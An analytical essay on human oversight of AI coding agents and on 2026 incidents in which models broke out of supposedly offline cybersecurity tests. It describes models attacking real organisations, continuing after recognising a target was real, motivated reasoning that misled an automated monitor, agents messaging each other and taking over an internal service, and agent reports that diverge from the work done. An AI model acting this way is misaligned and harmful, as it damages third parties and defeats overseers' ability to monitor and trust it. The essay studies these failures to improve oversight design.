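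The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never deliberately read its reasoning, and those who looked at the log only skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that close watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small and soon finished. Noticing a problem early was also of limited use. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

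That left most of the checking until the end. One developer approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer's exact knowledge of the code when making decisions. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite a while working out how the program was put together just to change a font size. This is a mild form of the out-of-the-loop problem. Each correction also required another full review, since the agent might have changed other parts of the code too.

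### Shortcuts

To review less, the developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer if they agreed. Agreement rules out some random errors, but an ambiguous prompt can mislead both agents in the same way.

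To judge the agent's work, several developers read the plan carefully, assumed the agent had followed it, and paid little attention to the steps it took. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. A plan is much shorter than the code, and developers who helped write the plan understand it well. But it describes what the agent intended to do before it met any obstacles. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the agent's closing report may also resemble the plan more than the work the agent did.

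Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but some shortcuts are riskier than others, and we cannot tell from the interviews how many errors each one lets through. Relying on tests is risky because they miss silent defects.

### One fly for the whole group

A case from a computational biology laboratory shows that checking an agent's result can fail to reveal a wrong method. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how the laboratory's scientists tested agents on ordinary lab tasks. One task used videos showing fruit flies and a small light that went on and off. Tracking software had already estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with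 it off, then average each of those two figures across the flies.

The agent delivered a tidy file with figures close to the known answer, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. They discovered the problem when they went through the agent's steps. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong." The agent had skipped the averages for individual flies and used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed.

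Invented speeds for three flies, in millimetres per second, show why the result looked right.

| Fly | Light off | Light on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| B | 8 | 16 | +8 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 14 | +4 |

An agent that used only fly A would get exactly the right averages. With only fly B it would report twice the actual effect of the light, and with only fly C it would find no effect. Nobody could tell from the correct averages that the method would fail on the next set of flies.

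The scientists changed their minds as soon as they saw the steps, so they were not fixated. They had good reason to look at the steps because their job was to evaluate the agent, and no live research depended on the result. A scientist using the same agent for a real experiment would have no known answer to compare the result with, and would have less reason to open the record if the figures looked plausible.

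Ryo also described an error that a person could miss even after looking at the data. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging forward. Ryo's quick check was to plot the left and right legs, which should move alternately. This can reveal data that has nothing to do with walking. However, the programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can end up one frame away from the movement it describes. The plot would not reveal this shift because the legs still alternate, and the code runs without an error.

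More detailed instructions might have prevented both errors, and members of the laboratory argued about how much to specify. A prompt that gave every step would leave the agent little to work out, which would defeat the purpose of a test. In everyday use, writing such a prompt would also take up much of the time the scientist hoped to save.

### Several agents at once

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several agents at once, most commonly three. Many had started doing this because they did not want to wait for a single agent to finish.

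Developers supervising agents in several windows had lapses of memory and attention. After concentrating on one window, one developer returned to another and could not remember what they had asked the agent there to do. Others found that an agent had stopped to ask a question that nobody had answered. Developers most often missed requests for clarification and errors, which needed the quickest response.

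Some also lost track of which agent was working on which feature. For example, a developer may correctly remember that an agent has passed its tests, but think it was the agent working on payments instead of the one working on the search page. A freeze probe would miss this kind of mistake unless it included separate questions about each agent.

Agents can also interfere with each other's work. Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that agents would not edit the same parts. One who had let them overlap spent more time reconciling the changes than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another.

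Half of the developers kept written notes of decisions and results for each session, which helped them pick up where they left off. But one developer read such notes instead of the code. If the agent wrote the notes, a developer who does this relies on the agent's account of the work, including any mistakes in it.

### How many agents can one person handle?

Researchers who study the control of several robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call this number fan-out. Suppose an agent can work unattended for *N* minutes and then needs *I* minutes of a person's time. While the first agent is working, the person can attend to *N*/*I* others. Adding the first agent gives

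fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

If each agent can work unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of interaction, one person can handle six agents (10/2 + 1). But a person who returns to an agent after dealing with five others may need two more minutes to work out what it has been doing. The interaction then takes four minutes, and the number of agents one person can handle drops to 3.5, or three whole agents. Careful review reduces it further. The times in the table are invented.

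| What the person does at each visit | Minutes | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question and gives the next instruction | 2 | 6 |
| Also rebuilds the picture of the agent's work | 4 | 3 |
| Also spends six minutes reviewing the result | 10 | 2 |

These are upper limits. With six agents in the first row, the person is busy for all 12 minutes of every cycle, and any delay leaves an agent waiting. Real agents also don't finish in turn. The formula also assumes that nothing goes seriously wrong while an agent is unattended, which is reasonable for an agent editing a test copy but not for one that can delete live data.

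Most coding agents work unattended for far less than ten minutes at a time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the typical turn (the work between one user message and the next) lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten were shorter than a minute and a half. If each turn needs two minutes of attention, the formula allows only one agent, and a developer who runs several on short tasks will mostly keep them waiting. Running several makes sense for the rare long tasks, the longest of which took close to an hour.

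### A dashboard for parallel work

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to reduce the time developers spend keeping track of agents. Before the work starts, it analyses the tasks, shows which depend on each other or change the same files, and proposes an order. It then records each session and summarises it at different lengths. A dashboard has a card for every task. The card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

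Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, tried ParallelPilot in a laboratory. Each worked for up to 20 minutes on one small app with ParallelPilot and on another with only the usual coding assistant. Both apps came with six tickets (short descriptions of changes to make). The figures are averages except in the second row, and the last five rows are participants' own ratings out of 7.

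| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
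| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |

People completed 63% more tickets per minute and were much more likely to say that they noticed when an agent needed them. They improved less at knowing what each agent was doing, and that improvement fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences in control and in redirecting agents could easily be due to chance.

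The study therefore gives good evidence that a dashboard helps people keep agents busy, but not that it helps them catch mistakes. Participants did not have to review the code. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched an actual change in the program, which is a much weaker test than looking for silent defects. If participants had reviewed everything, they might not have been able to supervise the extra agent. The awareness scores are also only self-ratings. One of the two participants who did not prefer ParallelPilot worried about losing control and had ended up "not thinking as hard".

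### How often developers approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, when it still asked by default for permission before each action. New users switched this off and let every action through in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

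In February, Anthropic took this as a sign of good supervision. On this view, beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which requires following the work. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Independent data also suggest that users stay actively involved. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, people interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. After another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often when the agent had written virtually all of the code.

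But people push back only against problems they can see, so they can miss defects that cause no visible failure. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 possible security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. A scanning program counted these possible weaknesses, and the projects may have differed in other ways, so poor review may not explain the whole gap.

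Users also can't count on the agent to tell them when it needs help. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of turns.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks, because someone who sees every permission request can object by refusing one, while someone who has switched the requests off has to interrupt. If a new user got ten requests per turn (an invented number) and refused 3% of them, they would refuse at least one in 26% of turns (1 − 0.97¹⁰), before counting interruptions. An experienced user who interrupts in 9% of turns could therefore be intervening far less often than the new user.

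### Have they stopped looking?

By August, Anthropic was arguing instead for replacing permission requests with "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each action and blocks the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

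A high approval rate doesn't show that people are supervising poorly, because most requests may be harmless. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who approves 97% is being too strict. A better measure is how often people refuse dangerous requests, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one request on the screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Six testers refused a command that auto mode had let through, so adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the total blocked only to 943.

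Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because most missed them even at the start. They may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was defending its new default.

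Seeing fewer permission requests does not necessarily make people read them more carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people responded to seven actions that overstepped an agent's task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of them. Others, who first wrote rules about what the agent could do, what it must never do and when it had to ask, saw fewer requests but approved 66.8% of the overreaching ones. Their rules blocked some overreaching actions automatically, but 148 of 245 (60%) still went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

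The two views of experienced users are compatible if people have moved their attention elsewhere. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of permission requests, so they evidently read some of what they approve. Plans are also easier to judge than isolated commands, and the developers in the interviews put much of their effort into plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes the untested hypothesis that developers who watch the agent and interrupt it review permission requests less closely.

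There is good evidence that people neglect permission requests, but much less evidence that they compensate by watching the agent work. Researchers could test this by planting harmful actions in the sessions of experienced users who have switched the requests off, and counting how many the users stop in time. The test would need to include actions that do their damage within seconds, because a user can supervise attentively, interrupt a minute later, and still fail to prevent the harm.

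## Cybersecurity tests that were not isolated, 2026

Anthropic's paid testers had the dangerous commands on their screens when they approved them, but nobody was watching when Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during some of the company's own cybersecurity tests. Staff thought the test environment had no internet connection. It had one by January 2026, and nobody at Anthropic found out until late July.

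The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but in seven runs the models reached the real internet and attacked outside systems. The model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run, so there was time for someone to step in.

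### From the first incident to the revised account

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this accident prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access.

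| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic will disclose in July |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review, finds signs of internet access and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model |
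| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and starts contacting the three organisations affected |
| 30 July | It publishes its first account |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| 31 August | It partly revises its explanation |
| 9 September | It publishes a full reassessment |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

AI agents did the first search because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to publish quickly. The agents missed a set of runs that had also been online. Anthropic reported in September that staff came across these runs while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

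One of them was the January incident. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, which a human reading the transcript would probably have noticed. A fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command to give up from working, so the model continued until it had used up its budget.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This result is only moderately reassuring, because a search that catches three-quarters of incidents would still find all four known ones 32% of the time (0.75⁴).

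### Why nobody noticed

Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also calls the access unintentional and promises a clearer process for documenting the setup and assumptions of each test. Neither company explains whose job it was to check the connection. Some of Irregular's tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use it, so customers had a reason to ask whether a test was connected.

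Sharing a job can make it less likely that anyone does it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company checks the connection 80% of the time when the job is clearly its own, but only 30% of the time when it assumes a partner has done it. The check would be missed 20% of the time if one company were responsible, but 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) if two companies relied on each other.

Other developers made the same mistake. OpenAI (2026) also believed Irregular's tests were isolated until Irregular told it otherwise on 29 July. *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (The Nightly, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed an incident at Meta to the same fault. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that Irregular had run that test too.

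The logs contained evidence of the incidents, but it was hard to find. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Hacking exercises also produce suspicious-looking logs when they go as planned, so ordinary security software flags most of what the model is supposed to do.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99⁶). A 50% chance would have required a sample of about 11%, or more than 15,000 transcripts.

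Testing the connection directly before each exercise would have been far easier, and Anthropic now requires this. It also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if staff are wrong about the connection.

The old wording may also have helped the mistake go unnoticed. Anthropic told the models they were offline in a simulation, and two of them kept describing the real internet as simulated. A reviewer who skimmed their reasoning would have seen the company's own assumption repeated.

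Anthropic later showed that the model's reasoning could mislead an automated monitor. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Nobody has tested whether such reasoning would mislead human reviewers.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) caught a similar problem much sooner. It had deliberately given agents internet access in a test that started on 25 July. UK AISI reports that its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The team was watching network traffic, which did not depend on how the agents described their situation. But its task was also easier, because staff knew the agents had internet access and agents had acted against real people or organisations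 in 10 of 122 runs.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

At OpenAI, signs of trouble reached people before the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the company had intended to isolate its test agents from one another. It had also meant to control their internet access. The dates below come from an OpenAI technical report.

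| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board, and some forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using a message board | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 and 6 July | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
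| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 and 20 July | A further alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it had been a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out between 11 and 13 July. Its staff had already seen agents communicate with each other and reach the internet, but apparently nobody had connected this with news of the attack.

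The response in early July comes closest to fixation. Responders had strong evidence that the isolation had failed. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and let testing resume, and agents were on the internet again the next day. They arguably treated each sign as a separate fault and kept believing that the environment as a whole was secure.

However, the people who saw the signs in May may not have been the ones making decisions in July. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' communication was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time. Wijk and colleagues can't settle this, because their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but adds that this is clear with hindsight.

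### Relying on what the models said

Anthropic also had to explain why its models had attacked real organisations. On 30 July, it mainly blamed the test setup, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By this account, the models had been told that everything was simulated and behaved accordingly. The evidence was mostly their written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation in two of the three incidents.

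The first account already contained facts that did not fit. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 had written early on that its plan to publish harmful software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic remarked that a human participant going to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

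Within a day, outside readers questioned the explanation because a model's written reasoning does not capture everything that determines its actions. They suggested inserting a thought such as "this looks like the real world" to see whether the attack stopped. They also questioned Anthropic's cautious optimism about the research model, which had stopped by itself, because the three models had faced different situations. Others accepted the explanation, including Willison, who repeated it the same day and concluded that AI companies should watch their test environments closely.

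By 31 August, Anthropic suspected that the models had engaged in motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in a way that let them continue. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with changes, questioned the models at different points and examined their internal activity.

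| Model | Evidence that it misunderstood its situation | Evidence that it was biased or reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It dropped its original plan in every replay that stated outright that a host was real | Weaker signs of reality made it admit the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often |
| Internal research model | It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and stopped after recognising a real company | It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point |
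| Opus 4.7 | Asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time | It said the company was real 89% of the time, but questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays |

Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only about one in every 100 actions.

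That difference alone doesn't prove bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model only commented when it chose to. The original had also been told it was in a simulation, which was a legitimate reason to read ambiguous signs that way. The signs were also not independent, because a good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them.

The replays are more convincing. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of them. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. But the model could say that a target might be real without being convinced of it, and it did abandon the original plan when the evidence was unambiguous.

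The evidence from the model's internal activity is weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, a tool that translates this activity into text indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as only suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest.

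The revised account is better supported than the earlier one because it is based on experiments as well as what the models wrote. It also makes Anthropic's models look worse, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving. But language models graded many of the results, and the detailed analysis covers only three of the four incidents. METR has agreed to investigate all four independently.

In July, Anthropic made the same mistake as a user who judges a browsing agent's work from the agent's own summary. But it had said from the start that it would update the account if details changed, and it corrected its view within six weeks. The revision does not change what the staff got wrong, because biased reasoning may explain what the models did once they were online but not why nobody knew they could get online.

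### Fixation or missing instruments?

Nobody measured the staff's situation awareness in any of these cases, for example by asking them during a test whether the environment was connected. Most of what we know comes from accounts the companies wrote after they knew the outcome. Calling the staff's mistake fixation is therefore an interpretation.

Fixation does not fit Anthropic's case well. The wrong belief lasted for about six months, and the logs contained evidence against it, but there is no sign that anyone saw that evidence and explained it away. Once the company looked, it stopped its tests the same day. OpenAI's accident seems to have had the same effect as a newly arrived colleague, giving Anthropic's staff a reason to ask a question they had not been asking.

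Missing instruments and unclear responsibility explain more than individual stubbornness does. If stubbornness were the cause, it would be a strange coincidence that several developers made the same mistake with one partner. The commentator thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, similarly calls the episode "also a failure of infrastructure and monitoring" and criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for leaving models unsupervised.

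The two explanations partly overlap, because people who are sure an environment is sealed have little reason to monitor it. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk, since nothing inside it is real. People who believed this would be less likely to make the checks that could disprove it, which is closer to complacency than to fixation. To tell whether there was also fixation, an investigator would need to find out whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed something odd in a log before July, and how they had interpreted it.

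## What an oversight interface should be required to do

The logs from the cybersecurity tests contained evidence that the environment was online, but staff had no particular reason to search them. An interface that showed whether the environment had internet access might have exposed the mistake on the first day.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) think a person in the loop can provide effective oversight, but only if the designers intend it and can give a substantive argument that the finished system achieves it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, they warn that someone who only approves predetermined decisions provides "a veneer of human oversight".

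The accidents and experiments suggest eight requirements that could form the basis of such an argument. An oversight interface should:

1. Show the state of the work from a source independent of the agent's account.
2. Keep changes of mode, permission or assumption visible until the overseer acknowledges them.
3. State what passing checks leave untested.
4. Show evidence against the current assessment, and the time since anyone last confirmed it independently.
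5. Help a returning overseer compare what they expected with what happened.
6. Ration interruptions according to the stakes and whether the action is reversible.
7. Give a second reviewer the evidence before the first person's diagnosis.
8. Support regular tests of overseers with questions and planted faults.

### Showing the agent's reasoning

A more familiar proposal is to show people more of the agent's reasoning. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues described three levels of transparency, which roughly match Endsley's levels of situation awareness. At the first level, a display shows the agent's goals, current state and planned actions. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds its forecast of the results. For example, a coding agent might report that it is installing an older version of the payment software (level one), that the newest version is incompatible with the tax calculator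 (level two), and that it expects to update the software again within a month (level three).

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested part of this idea with a simulated military convoy. Sixty people each guided three vehicles through a town on three half-hour missions while watching camera feeds for hostile figures and answering a commander's questions. On each mission, an agent suggested six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones from the commander's messages, which were mixed with messages for other units.

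One group saw only the agent's suggestions, a second also saw its reasons, and a third saw the reasons and how many hours old the underlying information was. Wright and colleagues measured complacency by counting how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

Complacency fell when the agent gave its reasons, but it rose again when the agent also gave the age of its information, and people's trust in the agent became less accurate. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. A four-hour-old report of danger might mean that the danger had passed or that nobody had checked since, and participants could not find out which.

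In the first experiment, participants saw information only about their current route. In the second, they also saw information about the suggested route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. The age of the information still seemed to make things worse, and individual differences mattered more than in the first experiment.

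Neither experiment tested the model's third level, because the age of a report is not a forecast. Also, one in three suggestions was wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users of a good agent.

Other experiments generally suggest that transparency improves awareness and performance without adding workload, though results vary with the task and the type of agent. In van de Merwe's dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, for example, transparency about an autonomous ship's collision avoidance affected people's awareness and performance but not their workload.

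The main objection to this approach is that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users rarely study every detail of an explanation, that the explanation may be wrong, and that it can lead people to settle on a judgement before they have thought for themselves. The checklist in the browsing agent's log made people more confident in this way.

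The objection is strongest when the agent writes its own explanation, so the first four requirements concern facts the overseer can check without relying on the agent's account. Those facts could also create false confidence, so any trial of a new display should count the errors people catch.

### Displays built around events

In *How to Make Automated Systems Team Players* (2002), Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods argued that having data on a screen does not mean people can see what a system is doing. Like Lützhöft and Dekker, they wanted displays that highlight events, likely developments and unusual patterns.

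The label "Publishing: automatic" shows only the current setting, so an overseer who last looked when publishing required approval may overlook it. The message "Publishing changed from 'ask first' to 'automatic' at 13:31" makes it clear that something the overseer knew is no longer true. Similarly, a row of eight identical marks for eight failed attempts is easier to notice than eight paragraphs spread through an activity log.

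Christoffersen and Woods based their case on how people work with automation, and did not show by experiment that such displays help people catch more errors. But their emphasis on events suggests a way to avoid the ambiguity that Wright and colleagues found. The interface could show that the agent has changed the code since it was tested, rather than that the test result is 40 minutes old. Depending on what has changed, a result may be worthless after five minutes or still good after two days.

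The display has to leave most information out. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) argues that overseeing coding agents depends less on exposing more information than on making the relevant information accessible at the right time. Its interface is a graph of how an agent's edits affect a project's structure, which developers see when they evaluate the work or redirect the agent.

### The real state, and what has changed

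Independent evidence of the state of the work would have addressed several of the failures described earlier. The Royal Majesty's radar showed Nantucket while the map showed open water, and the restaurant's cart held two items while the agent's log listed three. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a speedometer, which measures speed more accurately than a driver can judge it.

For a coding agent, the interface could read the state of a pull request directly from the hosting service, or query the live server for the version it is running. This should take little work for common services but a lot for unusual ones, since someone has to build and maintain each connection. Designers also have to check that the agent can't alter the source, because a status file the agent can edit isn't independent of the agent's own account.

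The evidence for this requirement is fairly good but indirect. Information from independent sources ended the mistake on the Royal Majesty and alerted the UK's AI Security Institute to its agents' behaviour within days. But TaskVM, which also displays the actual state, did not make people's interventions more successful. Showing the true state lets people notice an error only if they look at it.

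Second, the interface should clearly report changes that are easy to miss, such as the Royal Majesty's switch to dead reckoning. A better notice would give the old setting, the new one, and the time and cause of the change, and stay on the screen until the overseer acknowledged it. The new setting should remain visible after that, because people also forget changes they have acknowledged.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent may behave differently after a model update, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), wider access to tools or a change in what it remembers about the user. Some of these changes happen without the user's knowledge. An overseer's mental model of an agent could therefore become outdated overnight, even if the project stayed the same.

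If every small change required acknowledgement, people would soon dismiss the notices without reading them. The interface should require acknowledgement only for changes that affect what the agent is allowed to do or how the overseer should interpret its results. A new assumption that customers live in Washington State would qualify, but a new file name usually would not. The evidence for persistent notices comes mainly from accidents rather than experiments.

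### Gaps in the evidence

A general warning about the limits of testing is not enough. Dissanayake and colleagues gave all their participants such a warning, but the participants still missed most of the silent defects. Without knowing what the checks covered, they had to guess where the gaps were.

Third, the interface should be required to name those gaps. A warning such as "No test covers refunds" helps the supervisor decide what to do next, unlike "Tests may not cover everything", which is true of any program. One participant in the study found a defect after noticing such a gap. Pointing out the gap would probably help others do the same, but the study did not compare specific warnings with general ones.

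Finding gaps in the tests automatically is difficult. Coverage tools record which lines of code ran during the tests, but a line can run without the tests checking the case that matters. In the timetable task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, but a test with two overlapping classes would have run the faulty line and passed. The interface therefore has to compare the tests with a list of what the program must do. Writing that list takes time, and if the agent writes it, a requirement it misunderstood may be missing from both the list and the tests.

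The fourth requirement is that the interface keep displaying existing evidence that contradicts the current assessment. At Kegworth, the vibration reading had fallen by the time the commander reviewed what had happened. An interface that still showed the highest reading would have made his review more useful. For a coding agent, the interface might show a failed trial payment next to the claim that payments work, even after later trials have passed.

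The same part of the display should show when anyone last confirmed the assessment independently, and what has changed since. When the Royal Majesty ran aground, about 34 hours had passed since the last reliable independent check of its position. The hourly plots on the chart would not have counted as independent checks.

Showing too much contrary evidence can also do harm. The trainee anaesthetists who jumped between diagnoses did no better than those who stuck to one, and most long agent runs produce some odd results. The display should therefore favour results that would be unlikely if the current assessment were correct. Choosing them requires judgement, and a language model that shares the agent's misunderstanding may choose badly.

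### Returning to a run

People who supervise several agents spend most of their time away from any one of them. With ParallelPilot's dashboard, users' ratings of how well they noticed when an agent needed them improved more clearly than their ratings of how well they knew what each agent was doing. The fifth requirement concerns knowing what each agent is doing.

Before leaving, the overseer could write down two or three things they expect to find when they return, such as "only the test copy has changed" or "refunds still work". The interface would put each expectation next to the recorded result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar step, which they call pre-commitment. People record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the recommendation can't influence it. The record also shows what they believed at the time, which people tend to misremember once they know the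 outcome.

Writing down expectations takes perhaps a minute, and busy people will be tempted to skip it. The interface could fill in the agent's plan instead, but then both columns would come from the agent, and its report may match its plan even when the work does not. The evidence for this requirement is weaker than for the others so far. It comes from research on how early recommendations influence people and from interviews in which developers described memory lapses.

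### When to interrupt

Every interruption costs attention, so the sixth requirement is to save interruptions for cases where they are likely to prevent serious harm. Suppose *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, *q* the probability that the overseer would stop it if asked, *L* the loss this would prevent, and *c* the cost of interrupting. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

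If an action is easy to undo, *L* is only the time it takes to undo it. Suppose 1% of a certain type of action is harmful, and each interruption takes three minutes. If a harmful action takes ten minutes to undo, asking the overseer saves only 0.1 minutes on average, even if the overseer stops every harmful action. If a harmful action destroys 40 hours of work, asking an overseer who catches half of the harmful actions saves 12 minutes on average.

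The value of *q* depends on how often the interface has asked before. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With the same invented 1% and 40 hours, a request would save about 4.1 minutes at the start but only 1.2 minutes later, which is less time than it takes up. Too many trivial requests can make an important one useless. The interface should still block the dangerous action until a stronger check has taken place, such as a trial on a copy of the data.

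Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, proposes a similar scheme for air traffic control. The system would give information, make a recommendation, make an urgent recommendation, or prepare an action that the controller can accept in one step. The choice would depend on severity, time pressure, reversibility, who has authority and how confident the system is in its assessment. Hildebrandt describes how to build this in a simulated environment but does not report how controllers performed with it.

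Some actions happen too fast for a request to the overseer to help. The National Academies call people in such cases "on the loop". Nobody expects them to intervene before an error occurs, but they may be able to switch the automation off or change its later behavior. For these actions, an interface needs automatic limits that the overseer sets and reviews.

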